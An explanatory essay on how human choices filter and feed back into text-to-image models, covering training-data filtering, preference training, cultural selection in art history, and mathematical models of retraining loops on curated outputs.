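# Human feedback and cultural selection as filters on AI-generated images

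## Where people choose among generated images

Text-to-image models such as Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly produce pictures from written descriptions, or prompts. *To Store or To Regenerate* (2026) puts Firefly's total output at more than 22 billion images by early 2025, and daily requests for AI images at roughly 80 million by 2026. People discard some of these pictures and post others, and some people score pictures for the companies that build the next model.

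Critics, buyers and institutions have long made similar choices about human art, keeping some works, copying some and forgetting the rest, a process called cultural selection. Such a choice acts as a filter when it only determines which finished works survive or get seen, and as feedback when it changes what the maker, human or model, produces next. A gallery that rejects a painting is filtering, but the rejection also becomes feedback if the painter hears of it and paints differently.

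When people apply the phrase "putting humans back into the loop" to image models, it could mean that a person inspects the model's output or that a person's taste changes what the model produces next year. People already choose at five points in the life of a generated image, and the question is what the phrase would mean at each.

### From noise to picture

A model needs captioned pictures to learn from. Text found beside images on the web often describes them poorly, so developers commonly have another AI model write new captions. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) says that Meituan's LongCat team prepared captions at four levels of detail for a collection of 1.2 billion samples and used the most detailed level 65% of the time.

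Training then consists of spoiling pictures and having a neural network work out the damage. Tencent's WeChat Vision team sets out a common version, flow matching, in *WeLM-Image* (2026). The software first compresses a picture into a list of numbers, z. It draws random noise ε of the same size and blends the two:

z_t = (1 − t)z + tε

Here t runs from 0 (the clean picture) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the blend, the caption and t, and predicts ε − z, the direction from picture to noise. The software measures the squared error and adjusts the network to reduce it. Because the caption helps with the prediction, the network gradually learns which shapes and textures go with which words.

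To make a picture, the software starts from pure noise and uses the user's prompt in place of the caption. The network estimates the direction towards noise, the software takes a small step the opposite way, and they repeat this until a picture emerges. The standard Tencent model takes 50 steps, and a faster version takes eight.

The starting noise is random, so one prompt can produce any number of different pictures for people to choose from. Midjourney's help page *Seeds* compares the noise to television static. A seed, which is a whole number between 0 and 4,294,967,295, determines the noise, and the service picks a new seed each time unless the user sets one. A model is therefore best thought of as a probability distribution over images, and each request draws a new sample from it.

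### Filtering the training data

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) illustrates human choice with a picture that a Midjourney user requested, "butterfly going to the bathroom". People make the first choices that affect such a picture before it exists, when they select the photographs used to train the model. A model that can draw it has presumably learned butterflies and bathrooms from separate photographs.

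The Tencent team kept about 0.6 billion of its initial 5 billion or so images. Its software removed small, blurred, duplicate and sexually explicit pictures, and scored each picture for visual appeal. To build the scorer, the team had people and other models judge which of two pictures was better, turned the judgements into a ranking, and trained a program to reproduce it. The LongCat team used a ready-made scorer, the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, and discarded everything below 4.5, a threshold it chose to remove poor pictures while keeping enough diversity. Human experts picked images by hand only at a late stage, with a set of hundreds of thousands, looking at composition, lighting and emotional expression.

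A photographer whose butterfly picture falls below the line never hears of the rejection, so for the photographer this is only a filter. It also gives the model indirect feedback, because changing the training pictures changes the model. An experiment in the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) shows that this effect can be large and, evidently, unintended. The developers trained an early version of their model with and without one additional filter, which dropped very dark, very bright and very elongated images. Although the filter had nothing to do with taste, adding it lowered the score for rendering written text from 0.5243 to 0.1180 and worsened a measure of distance from real images at all 32 checkpoints. The developers abandoned the filter.

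More human involvement here would have to be mostly indirect, because one person looking at each of Tencent's 5 billion images for one second would need about 158 years. People can set the criteria, check samples, supply the judgements that a scoring program imitates, and hand-pick the small final sets.

### Comparing outputs for preference training

Once a model can generate images, its developers can collect preference data, which are records of which images people like. The LongCat team generated six candidates for each prompt and had annotators score them from 1 to 5. It discarded the 3s as uninformative and paired images that scored 4 or 5 with images that scored 1 or 2. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where users compare images from two models without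 knowing which model made which.

To turn votes into something a computer can use, researchers usually assume that every image x has a hidden number r(x), its reward, and that people choose better-rewarded images more often without doing so every time. In the Bradley-Terry rule, the chance that a person picks image A over image B is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The probabilities depend only on the gap between the two rewards. With a gap of 0, each image is equally likely to be chosen. With a gap of 1, the image with the higher reward is chosen with probability 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or 73%, and with a gap of 2 it is chosen 88% of the time. Luce's choice rule extends this to any number of options, with a person picking each image with probability proportional to e raised to its reward.

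The rule is convenient, but it hides whether people disagree with each other or are each unsure. A 73% win rate for A could come from a crowd in which everyone wavers, or from one in which 73 people in 100 firmly prefer A and the other 27 firmly prefer B. A single reward number would be the same for both crowds, although a model that always drew A would disappoint nobody very much in the first and more than a quarter of the people in the second.

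A reward model is a program trained on preference data to predict how much people will like an image. Ban and colleagues built theirs by adding an output to an existing model that handles both text and images. The output gives a single score for a prompt and an image. Training adjusts the reward model so that the Bradley-Terry rule, applied to its scores, assigns high probability to the votes people cast.

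Preference training then adjusts the image model so that its pictures earn more reward. The developers normally do not want reward at any price, since the model could drift far from what it learned from real pictures. The usual aim is to make the following as large as possible:

E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward of images x from the adjusted model π. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has moved from its starting point π₀. This divergence is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over images from π, and it is zero when π equals π₀. The number β sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

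Suppose β is 1 and a model can draw only two butterflies, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and starts out drawing each half the time. Leaving the model alone gives a total of 0.50. Drawing only A gives the full reward of 1 minus a divergence penalty of 0.69, for a total of 0.31. The best policy draws A 73% of the time and scores 0.62. Ferbach and colleagues restate the general solution, in which the new probability of an image is proportional to π₀(x)·e^(r(x)/β). If β is cut to 0.1 in the example, the best policy draws A about 22,000 times as often as B. The penalty is thus much of the reason the model keeps producing less popular images.

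People's choices at this point are meant to serve as feedback. Humans are already in the loop, but less than the 5 million votes suggest. For one of their two models, Ban and colleagues generated 24 images for each of 48 prompts at every training step, and programs scored all 1,152. People had voted earlier, on other images. "Putting humans back" could mean collecting new votes on the images the model generates as training changes it, or asking a different set of people.

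### One picture out of four

After training, a user types the butterfly prompt. Midjourney returns four versions, and the user upscales the top left one, which means requesting it at a higher resolution. If all four had equal reward, Luce's rule would give each a 25% chance of being chosen. If one had a reward 1 higher than each of the other three, its chance would be 48%. However, the rule treats the four as separate options, so it does not account for how three near-identical butterflies shown with a different one may split the choices of users who like them.

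These picks have left a public record. For *JourneyDB*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected 4,692,751 image-prompt pairs from the public Midjourney channel on Discord, a chat service. They wanted to test how well AI systems understand generated images, not to study human taste. But according to Ferbach and colleagues, the dataset includes only upscaled images. If so, each user's pick decided which of the four butterflies entered the dataset.

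That makes the pick a filter. An upscale request does not in itself alter the model, so the next user who types the same words draws from the same distribution. Midjourney separately lets users turn their choices into feedback. Midjourney's *Personalization* explains that users can rank pairs of images and then have the service generate pictures that follow those rankings. The news site The Decoder reported that the first version used pair ratings and likes on Midjourney's Explore page, with a minimum of 200. The minimum later fell to 40 ratings, according to Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards*. This feedback changes what one person gets, although users can also borrow each other's settings.

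The Decoder reported that, for everyone else, Midjourney fills the gaps in a prompt with defaults that broadly reflect the community's combined preferences and biases. Someone who picks one of four generated images is plainly involved, but whether they are "in the loop" depends on whether anyone feeds that choice back into the model.

### Publication, likes and shares

The user now posts the butterfly. Other people like it, copy it or scroll past, and the platform shows it to more or fewer viewers. This filters the picture again, on a larger scale than one person's choice. It may well also act as feedback to the user, since someone whose butterfly does well has a reason to ask for more butterflies. The images people generate can then shift without any change to the model, because the prompts have changed.

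A company can also feed the public's reactions back to the model. Isajanyan, Shatveryan and colleagues did this in *Social Reward* (2024) at Picsart, an online editing platform whose members can rework each other's images. They counted each image's remixes, meaning the number of times other users had taken it to edit. They classed an image as popular if it was in the top 1% for remixes over ten months or if leading artists on the platform had remixed it. They compared these with images from the same prompts that enough people had seen but nobody had remixed. All the images appeared under one company profile, so a poster's large following could not inflate the count. This produced 3 million image pairs reflecting the behaviour of 1.5 million users.

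The team trained a reward model on the pairs and used it to score a million generated images. It then retrained a version of Stable Diffusion on the best and worst image for each prompt, with the worst marked as examples to avoid. The retrained model beat the original on about 76% of prompts, but the team measured this with the same reward model that had selected the training images. The team did not post the new images to see whether Picsart's members would remix them more. The study does show that remixes can serve as feedback without anyone annotating images. Members were looking for material to edit, and their choices influenced the model as a by-product. The team used remixes rather than likes or views because it considered a remix a sign of deeper engagement.

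People already choose among generated images and react to them in large numbers, but their reactions usually don't feed back into the model. Using them as feedback means deciding which ones should count, because a remix, a like and an angry comment are all signs of attention.

### Re-entry into later training data

A butterfly image on a public web page can end up in the next collection of training images. Ferbach and colleagues point to earlier research that found generated images in LAION-5B, a very large web collection that developers use for training. A retraining loop forms when each model learns partly or wholly from the outputs of earlier ones. The upscale request didn't change the model that made the butterfly, but it can influence later models, which may train on the image the user kept and never see the other three.

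Most research on such loops has concerned model collapse, the loss of quality or variety that can follow when models train repeatedly on their own outputs. Ferbach and colleagues summarise earlier theoretical work as finding that either collapse or stability is possible, depending on how much of each round's training data is generated and how much is reference data, which comes from outside the loop and is usually human-made. That earlier work treated generated images as if they went back into training without any human selection.

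It is harder to say how much generated material returns to training data. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages had AI-generated text in August 2026, but the estimate covers only text and is weak evidence about images. Developers of image models have also begun to exclude generated images from their training data. The LongCat team found that even a small share of them gave its model's output a "plastic" or "greasy" texture, and built a detector to remove them. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that papers are converging on this practice. Such a detector would remove the butterfly regardless of how many people had liked it.

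Re-entry is therefore both a filter and feedback, as the first point was, and the people who assemble the data control both points. They do make exceptions. The LongCat team barred generated images from the early stages of training but admitted some to the late fine-tuning set, after experts had checked them by hand for distortions, lack of realism and aesthetic flaws. There, "putting humans back into the loop" means, fairly precisely, that a generated image can be used to train the next model only if a person has first looked at it and approved it.

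## The argument from how human art is selected

The case for giving people more say over generated images often starts from the history of art. Visitors to a museum see what remains after generations of choosing, while someone who types a prompt sees whatever the model happened to draw. If choosing accounts for part of the difference in quality, more human choice ought to narrow it. In steps, the argument runs:

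1. Artists produce more than survives.
2. Audiences and institutions discard most of it.
3. Artists see the reactions and adapt.
4. So the art people admire reflects selection as well as making.
5. Raw model output lacks that selection.
6. So restoring human choice should improve it.

The steps about human art rest on sociology, psychology and literary history, most of it written before image models existed. The claim that raw output lacks selection is doubtful. Human choices in data filtering and preference training influence even the first picture a modern model returns, although no one has judged that particular picture.

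### How people select human art

Photographers routinely take more pictures than they keep. In *Making it up as you go along*, the sociologist Howard Becker describes learning photography around 1970. Photographers shot film in rolls of 36 exposures, often of the same person or place, and printed all 36 in miniature on a contact sheet. They then picked the frame whose light, composition or expressions best conveyed what they had by then decided to convey. They called this editing. In the darkroom, they went on to choose the contrast, exposure and developing time. Becker came to think that every kind of art is made through a series of choices like these, only some of which the artist makes.

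In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell gave this pattern a general name, blind variation and selective retention. *Notes On Creativity As Blind Variation And Selective Retention* (2017), a post on the blog Brettworks, explains blind variation as wandering that is open to chance discoveries, and selective retention as recognising those discoveries. Campbell was writing about thought, so one person could do both. When the idea is applied to audiences, other people do the recognising.

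"Blind" means roughly that whoever produces a variant does not know beforehand how useful it will be. Dean Keith Simonton, in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, describes each idea by its initial probability of occurring, its final utility, and how much the thinker knew about that utility in advance. On this account, selection matters most where foresight is poor, as when a photographer takes many frames because they cannot predict which will be best. Simonton also reports that psychologists had argued over Campbell's theory for more than half a century without settling it.

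"The Slaughterhouse of Literature", an essay by the literary historian Franco Moretti, shows how few novels are remembered. It opens with a page from the 1845 catalogue of a circulating library in Derby. The library wanted only successful books, yet just a couple of the titles still sound familiar. Moretti estimates that even a generous canon of 200 nineteenth-century British novels would be about 0.5% of those published. In his account, readers made the selection by buying one novel and ignoring its rivals. Publishers kept that novel in print, so the next generation could buy it again, and professors endorsed the result later. Moretti told Salon in 2014 that it was audiences who made Aeschylus, Shakespeare and Ibsen the pillars of the dramatic tradition.

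The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, in *Creativity and Genius*, gives institutions more weight, and places genius in a system of three parts rather than in one person's mind. The individual produces something new by drawing on the domain, which is the existing body of symbols, rules and works. The field is the people who decide whether the new thing enters the domain. In a passage that Koch quotes in *On creativity*, Csikszentmihalyi lists the field for visual art as teachers, curators, collectors, critics and foundations. In-Mind's *Creativity is More Than a Trait* gives the example of a school art contest in which the art teachers choose which children's pictures to hang in the hallways, so next year's pupils see only the winners.

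The school shows how selection can change later art even if no artist ever responds to a critic, because newcomers learn from the work the field kept. Filtering an image model's training data works in much the same way.

Living artists adapt too, often before anyone has reacted. In *Art Worlds* (1982), Becker argues that artists make innumerable small decisions while considering whether and how they could defend them. *Art Worlds as Collectives* (Kirchberg and Zembylas, 2025), a chapter on Becker's theory, gives the example of a film that does badly with a test audience and goes back to the screenwriter and the director. Becker also drew on the literary scholar J. H. Sutherland, who studied the archives of the firms that published Dickens, Thackeray, George Eliot and Hardy. Sutherland found that publishers suggested changes to plots and language, and insisted on formats that suited the lending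 libraries.

This complicates the use of Campbell's idea of blind variation. The more an artist has absorbed an audience's taste, the less blind the variation is, and some of the selection behind a painting happened before the artist had made anything to discard.

### Gwern's application to image models

In *Model Collapse Won't Happen*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2022) applied this reasoning to image models in the weeks after OpenAI announced DALL·E 2. Gwern was answering the fear that generated pictures would flood the web and spoil the training data of later models. Critics were also complaining that the impressive DALL·E 2 pictures were cherry-picked. Gwern replied that all samples are cherry-picked, and that people typically filter human work much harder than machine work. Photographers, for example, are judged only by the pictures selected from a shoot.

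The argument depends on the fact that it is easier to recognise a good picture than to make one. Someone who cannot draw a hand can still see that a drawn hand has six fingers. People's choices can therefore pass on a standard they could not meet themselves, and a model that learns from the chosen pictures may do better than the model that made them. The more heavily people filter the pictures, the more the later model learns. Failures are useful too, since a later model could learn what to avoid from a deformed hand posted with the tag "#dall-e-fail". People also spread, edit and copy the good pictures, and other users imitate them and get better at using the system.

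This can work only if the next training set includes the picture and the reaction together. A machine-written caption might describe the hand but would probably leave out the mockery, and the LongCat team keeps generated pictures out of most of its training. Such a model would get public reactions mainly from deliberate collection, as at Picsart, and hardly at all from the web at large.

Selection also cannot produce images that a model never generates. Gwern notes in passing that no feasible amount of selection would have got current images out of older models. If one image in 20 is good, a user needs 20 tries on average to find a good one, but if only one in a billion is good, the search is impractical. Developers had to build better models before users had much to choose from.

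Gwern offers an argument but no experiment. The analogy with human art combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that selection improves what people see, which requires only a filter. The second is that makers learn from selection, which requires feedback. The third is that the works people keep are better by some standard other than having been kept.

### Whether selection improves what people see

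Taking the best of several pictures raises quality even if the maker learns nothing. If the quality of a model's pictures follows a bell curve and the chooser judges it perfectly, the best of four is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the model's mean, and the best of 36 is about 2.1 above it. On the same assumptions, if readers had kept exactly the best 0.5% of nineteenth-century novels, the surviving novels would average 2.9 standard deviations above the mean for all novels of that century. A museum's paintings would therefore be better on average than a model's unselected output even if the painters and the model were equally good, because the museum shows only paintings from the top of the distribution.

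To test the claim, researchers would have one group of people choose among outputs and a second group rate all of them without knowing which had been chosen. If the first group also did the rating, its ratings would mostly repeat its choices.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang objects that choosing among finished outputs comes too late. He thinks art results from a great many choices made while creating it, and a short prompt contains very few of them, so the program has to supply the rest. According to *A Mean Defense* (Bauman, 2025), Chiang holds that language models supply an average of other writers' choices, "equivalent to the least interesting choices possible".

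Selecting a picture may convey far less information than making one. Picking one picture out of four conveys at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, as much as the answers to two yes-or-no questions, and picking one frame out of 36 conveys at most about 5.2 bits. A painter who makes a thousand independent either-or decisions contributes up to 1,000 bits. To contribute as much by picking one finished picture, a user would have to choose among 2^1000 of them, a number with 302 digits.

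Peter Bauman, who edits the digital-art publication Le Random, replies that generative models do not average anything. A model that has learned what faces look like draws new faces that fit the pattern but differ in skin tone, expression and lighting. Bauman blames dull results on the prompt, and adds that many artists who use these systems treat a single image as one brushstroke in a larger work. Dmitri Cherniak, who made *Ringers*, a series of images generated by code, wanted collectors to gather several, some fancy and some a little dull, and arrange them in their own grid.

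Bauman is right about the mechanics, but this shows that "average" is the wrong word more than it answers the complaint about choices. A model that samples from a distribution will still mostly return typical pictures. The philosopher Emanuele Arielli (2024) similarly argues in *Made by and for humans?* that users start from a default of idyllic landscapes, rich colours and magazine-cover faces, and need enough "escape velocity" to get away from it and impose their own vision.

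A better answer to Chiang is that users can choose repeatedly. Someone who picks one butterfly, rewrites the prompt, generates four more and picks again is making a series of choices, as Becker's photographers did. With each round, the picture reflects the person's choices a little more. But the photographers also chose where to stand and when to press the shutter, and a user who only picks from what appears makes no equivalent choices. Chiang's objection doesn't refute the claim that selection improves what people see, but it does suggest that selection is a weak substitute for making a picture.

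### Whether selection teaches the maker

To show that a model learns from people's choices, researchers would have to compare its unselected outputs before and after training on those choices. They would also need to train a second copy on the same number of randomly chosen images, because extra training can change a model whatever images are used. Ferbach and colleagues have proved that retraining on chosen images can raise the average reward, under assumptions that need separate examination. The evidence for human art is less complete than the argument implies.

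With a graduate seminar, Moretti read about twenty detective stories from the time of Arthur Conan Doyle and sorted them by how they used clues. Quite a few of Doyle's rivals used none, and readers have completely forgotten those writers. That fits the idea that readers selected for clues, but it is weak evidence, because readers have also forgotten the rivals who did use clues. Moretti then read all 108 mystery stories that a research assistant had found in the *Strand* magazine for the first decade of Sherlock Holmes. If writers were learning from readers, stories without clues should have become rarer, and stories with clues that a reader could decode should have become more common. Neither happened. Doyle was hardly more consistent, and used decodable clues in at most four of the *Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*.

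Moretti considers two explanations. The rivals may still have been looking for something better than clues, and one of them tried a heroine who predicts crimes from people's personalities. Or writers may learn their trade once and then be unable to change, so that clues took hold only with Agatha Christie's generation. If the second explanation is right, readers' choices changed the genre even though few of its existing authors learned from them.

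Francisco Goya's late paintings raise a different difficulty, because he had no audience to learn from when he made them. He painted them on the walls of his own house, and other people discovered them after his death. One of them, *Saturn Devouring His Son*, is now among the most recognisable pictures in the world. The paintings show that a particular work can be very good without anyone's reaction to it reaching the artist. A defender of the argument could fairly reply that Goya had painted for patrons for decades by then and knew very well how people looked at pictures. But almost every artist has had an audience at some time, so this reply makes the claim about feedback hard to refute. The defender could also fairly say that the paintings were selected later, when somebody decided to take them off the walls and a museum decided to hang them. But that selection was a filter, and Goya could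 not have learned anything from it.

Writers on internet forums have tried to explain "slop", the dismissive word for mass-produced, low-quality content, using a scale of how quickly audiences respond. Their explanation, if correct, would reverse the argument's conclusion. Goya is at the slow end, followed by a film director whose audience responds every few years, a television producer with a delay of about a month, and a YouTuber who posts every few days. Next comes a recommendation algorithm that chooses among many people's videos within hours and, at the fast end, an image generator connected to such an algorithm and updated continuously.

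The explanation distinguishes control, the effort that goes into getting one thing right, from selection, which means producing many things and keeping whichever do well. The makers of a 1990s film exercised a great deal of control and learned what audiences thought months or years later. On YouTube, thousands of people make finished videos, and the algorithm selects among them using viewers' immediate reactions. According to the forum argument, content gets sloppier as feedback becomes faster and stronger and as selection replaces control. If so, feeding likes back into an image model would make its pictures worse.

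The scale does not establish this, because feature films and short videos also differ in budget, length, number of makers and what people want from them. The ranking by sloppiness is also one writer's impression. A fair test would keep the model and subjects fixed and vary only how quickly and strongly people's reactions changed the output.

There is also reason to think audiences don't always reward slop. The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, describes art as a recursive and even adversarial exchange. Audiences want something they can understand but dislike whatever is formulaic, predictable or corny, and their taste changes as they exercise it. An audience like that would eventually turn against any formula, including one it had created. This safeguard works for an image model only if developers keep collecting new votes, because a reward model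 trained once on old votes will go on scoring a picture highly after the voters have tired of it.

No such test can settle one version of the forum argument. People who hold it accept that slop may be enjoyable, even good, but object that an algorithm with enormous power to optimise made it to please. They value a picture partly for how it came about, so they can accept that ratings improve without changing their minds.

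### Whether selection tracks merit

So far, "better" has meant better according to the choosers. David Hume gives the classic reason for trusting them in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He admits that tastes differ widely, even among people who grew up together under the same government, and relies on time to show which works are good. Authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable for a while, but Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years later, despite every change of climate, government, religion and language. *Literary Criticism of David Hume* (Literariness, 2017) explains that Hume wants individual judgements to fit into a "durable admiration" shared by people of various times and cultures.

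This is in effect a statistical argument. Suppose each generation's verdict on a poem equals the poem's merit plus an error specific to that generation. If the errors are independent, averaging n verdicts divides the variance of the error by n, so after 20 generations only 5% of it remains. But if each generation copies the one before, the errors carry over and averaging removes much less of them.

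Moretti borrows a model in which people copy each other, from the economists Arthur De Vany and W. David Walls. In their model, a filmgoer's chance of picking a film is proportional to the share of earlier filmgoers who picked it. If two equally good films start with one viewer each and every new viewer follows this rule, the first film's eventual share of the audience is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. Mathematicians have proved this for the setup, which they call Pólya's urn. There is therefore a 40% chance that one of the two films ends up with at least 80% of the viewers. Real listeners behaved somewhat like this in the Music Lab experiment, where separate groups received the same songs.

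Moretti accepts the model but denies that the winners are arbitrary, arguing that a formal device such as the clue first gets readers talking. Early popularity did go with later fame. In the historian James Raven's ranking of novelists by editions printed between 1750 and 1769, Sterne, Fielding, Smollett, Defoe and Richardson are all in the top six. Moretti finds four other famous names in the top nineteen, and the remaining ten are writers the essay does not mention. Both explanations predict this pattern, however, because good novels and lucky ones would both sell early and stay famous.

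Becker (2013) is more sceptical than Moretti. In *Some Implications of the Equation Art=Work for the Sociology of Art*, he points out that works last when somebody makes it their job to store and protect them. The sociologists Gladys and Kurt Lang found that the wives of a generation of English etchers had preserved their husbands' prints, persuaded institutions to accept them and publicised them where they could. He thinks that revivals have similar causes, and that quality does not simply show through in the end. A conductor, publisher or curator decides to bring something back for reasons to do with their own work.

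Gatekeepers can also exclude people consistently. Csikszentmihalyi developed his model of individual, domain and field partly because of such a case. Twenty years after a study of art students, several of the men had won outstanding recognition and none of the women had. He concluded that something outside the women had held them back.

Even fair judges have to set a cut-off, and where they set it often depends on the available space. For *The Bus Show* of 1975, which Becker discusses in *Art Worlds*, Bill Arnold set out to fill the advertising panels of 500 New York buses with excellent photographs. At 17 to a bus, he needed 8,500. A museum showing the best of contemporary photography might have hung one or two hundred. Thousands of photographs would therefore have counted as excellent for the buses but not for the museum. The LongCat team could likewise have set its aesthetic cut-off higher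 or lower than 4.5.

A defender can grant nearly all of this, because selection can be useful without tracking merit perfectly. If the choosers' judgements correlate with merit at ρ, and both follow bell curves, the average gain from choosing is ρ times the gain from perfect judgement. At a correlation of 0.5, the picture rated highest of four is on average about half a standard deviation better than the mean. At zero, choosing changes which pictures people see without improving them. This reply answers the objection about luck better than the one about exclusion, because adding independent voters averages out their random errors but not a prejudice they share. A model that learned from their choices would learn that prejudice too.

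Measuring ρ would require a standard of merit independent of the people choosing, and it is not clear that one exists. In *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023) argue that art historians and critics developed the way museum visitors interpret art over time, to serve particular social functions, and that it is not innate. Arielli likewise finds no single "ground truth" of taste for a machine to learn. Most people may prefer a sunset to a trashcan, but a system that relied only on such averages would risk producing kitsch, which some of the same people would soon find dull.

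Researchers can still test parts of what Hume meant by durable admiration. They can check whether separate groups choose the same pictures when neither can see the other's choices, whether people still like their choices months later, and whether outsiders with different backgrounds agree. They can also hide who made each picture. Consistent results across these tests would not prove that the winning pictures have merit, but they would rule out most of the ways that luck, fashion and gatekeepers can make a picture win without it.

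## Mathematical models with one fixed taste

The simplest loop to analyse is one in which everyone shares the same taste and it never changes. Developers train a model, people choose among its pictures, and developers train the next model on the chosen pictures. Real curators disagree and their tastes change, but the simple case can be solved exactly, and it shows how filtering pictures becomes feedback to a model.

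### Retraining without choice

Some of what happens in such a loop would happen even if nobody selected the outputs. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studies models that learn from an unselected sample of their predecessor's output.

Suppose a model can make a fixed list of kinds of image, and each new model exactly copies the proportions in its training set of M pictures. A kind with probability 1/M appears once on average, but has about a 37% chance of not appearing at all. If it doesn't appear, no later model can make it. Rare kinds tend to disappear first, which Shumailov and colleagues call early collapse. In late collapse the range keeps shrinking, and in this simplified setting it always shrinks to a single kind of image. The surviving kind is random, and each kind's chance of surviving equals its share at the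 start.

Real networks can also introduce error because they are too limited to represent the true distribution or because training does not find the best available fit. Shumailov and colleagues also proved that if each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous one, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original data grows without limit.

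In their main experiment, they repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on text generated by its predecessor. Its perplexity on the original text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, rose from 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance fell only slightly.

### Cherry-picked samples

People rarely post a random sample of the pictures they generate. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) imitated this cherry-picking with a setting that many image generators have. Lowering it from 1 towards 0 makes the outputs more typical and usually better-looking. They trained models on photographs of faces and on handwritten digits, then trained each later model only on its predecessor's output.

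With the setting at 1, both quality and variety fell. The faces developed cross-hatched marks that got stronger with each generation, and the digits were illegible by the tenth. With the setting lowered to 0.7 for faces and 0.5 for digits, quality held up but variety fell faster. The digits stayed legible, but the model eventually drew little more than one version of each numeral.

In the bell-curve version, each round multiplies the expected variance by the setting, so at 0.7 only 17% of the variance is left after five rounds. However, this way of imitating people assumes that they always prefer the typical picture, and the loss of variety partly follows from that assumption. Someone who has just seen a hundred similar sunsets might well prefer an unusual one.

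### Choosing one image out of K

Ferbach and colleagues make no assumption about what people like. They assume only that every image x has a reward r(x) and that people follow Luce's choice rule. One round of their loop has three steps:

1. The current model, p_t, draws K images independently.
2. A person picks one of them by that rule.
3. Developers train the next model, p_{t+1}, on a very large number of such picks.

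They also assume perfect learning, so the next model exactly reproduces the distribution of the selected images. This removes all the errors that Shumailov and colleagues studied, so any change between rounds must come from the selection.

The new distribution then follows from counting. A picked image x could have been in any of the K positions, and by symmetry each position contributes equally. The probability of picking x is therefore K times the probability that the first image is x and beats the other K − 1:

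p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · H(x)

H(x) = E[ K·e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(x₁) + … + e^r(x_{K−1})) ]

The average is over K − 1 rivals drawn from the same model. H is a multiplier that is larger for images with higher rewards. It cannot exceed K, because even an image that wins every comparison is picked at most K times as often as the model draws it.

The formula supports Gwern's point that selection cannot produce images a model never makes, since zero multiplied by H is still zero. A very rare image also takes a long time to spread. With four images to choose from, its probability can at most quadruple in a round, so an image with a one-in-a-billion chance would need at least 15 rounds to become common, even if it won nearly every time it appeared. Real networks blend and generalise, so a retrained model may draw things its predecessor couldn't, but the proof gives no reason to attribute this to people's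 choices.

Ferbach and colleagues next prove that choosing raises the average reward. Their result is for e^r rather than r itself:

E_{t+1}[e^r] ≥ E_t[e^r] + ((K − 1)/K) · Var_t[e^r] / e^r*

Here r* is the highest reward the first model can reach. They describe the reward as rising in proportion to its variance, although strictly only the guaranteed minimum gain is proportional. Variance matters because picking one image changes nothing if all the images on offer are equally good. Each round of choosing therefore removes some of the differences that later rounds depend on.

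### A worked example

Suppose a model makes two kinds of image, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and people see two at a time. Let p be A's current share of the output. Both images are A with probability p², and then the pick is certainly A. The pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p), and then people pick A 73.1% of the time. A's share among the picks is therefore

p² + 2p(1 − p) · 0.731

Starting from an even split, the first three rounds are:

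- Round 1: 0.500² + 2 · 0.500 · 0.500 · 0.731 = 0.250 + 0.366 = 0.616
- Round 2: 0.616² + 2 · 0.616 · 0.384 · 0.731 = 0.379 + 0.346 = 0.725
- Round 3: 0.725² + 2 · 0.725 · 0.275 · 0.731 = 0.526 + 0.292 = 0.817

The same expression simplifies to p + 0.462 · p(1 − p). Here p(1 − p) is the variance of the reward, so the average reward rises by exactly 0.462 times that variance. The rise is 11.6 percentage points when A's share is 50%, but only about 4 points when it is 90%.

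The table compares this loop with two variants. In the first, half of each training set is reference data split evenly between A and B. In the second, people choose from a very large number of images.

| Round | Two images, picks only | Two images, half reference data | Very many images, picks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 61.6% | 55.8% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 72.5% | 58.6% | 88.1% |
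| 3 | 81.7% | 59.9% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 61.0% | over 99.9% |

### Where the loop ends

When the model trains only on the picked images, A's share approaches 100%. Ferbach and colleagues prove the general version: the model converges to its starting distribution restricted to the images with the highest reward, provided it initially gave those images some probability. Without choice, A and B would each have an even chance of being the one that survived, but with choice and perfect learning, A always survives.

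Images that tie for the highest reward keep their relative proportions, so the variety that remains depends on what people are indifferent to. If people cared only whether a hand had five fingers, every five-fingered hand would tie and the model would keep drawing all of them. But even a slight preference for one kind of hand would eventually lead the model to draw only that kind.

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves that this endpoint is unstable, because a tiny change in rewards can change it completely. If A and B both have reward 1, they stay at 50% each forever, but if A's reward is 1.01, A ends up with everything. The effect is small over a handful of model generations. With two images on offer, an advantage of 0.01 would take about 900 rounds to move A from 50% to 99%.

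The last column of the table connects the loop to preference training. When K is very large, the rivals' average settles down and the multiplier becomes e^r(x) divided by the model's average of e^r. After t rounds, an image's probability is proportional to

p₀(x) · e^(t·r(x))

Preference training with a divergence penalty gives π₀(x)·e^(r(x)/β), which is identical to the result of t rounds of selection when β = 1/t. One round therefore matches the earlier butterfly example with β = 1, and ten rounds match it with β = 0.1. Even when K is large, people choosing from an evenly mixed set still pick a B more than a quarter of the time.

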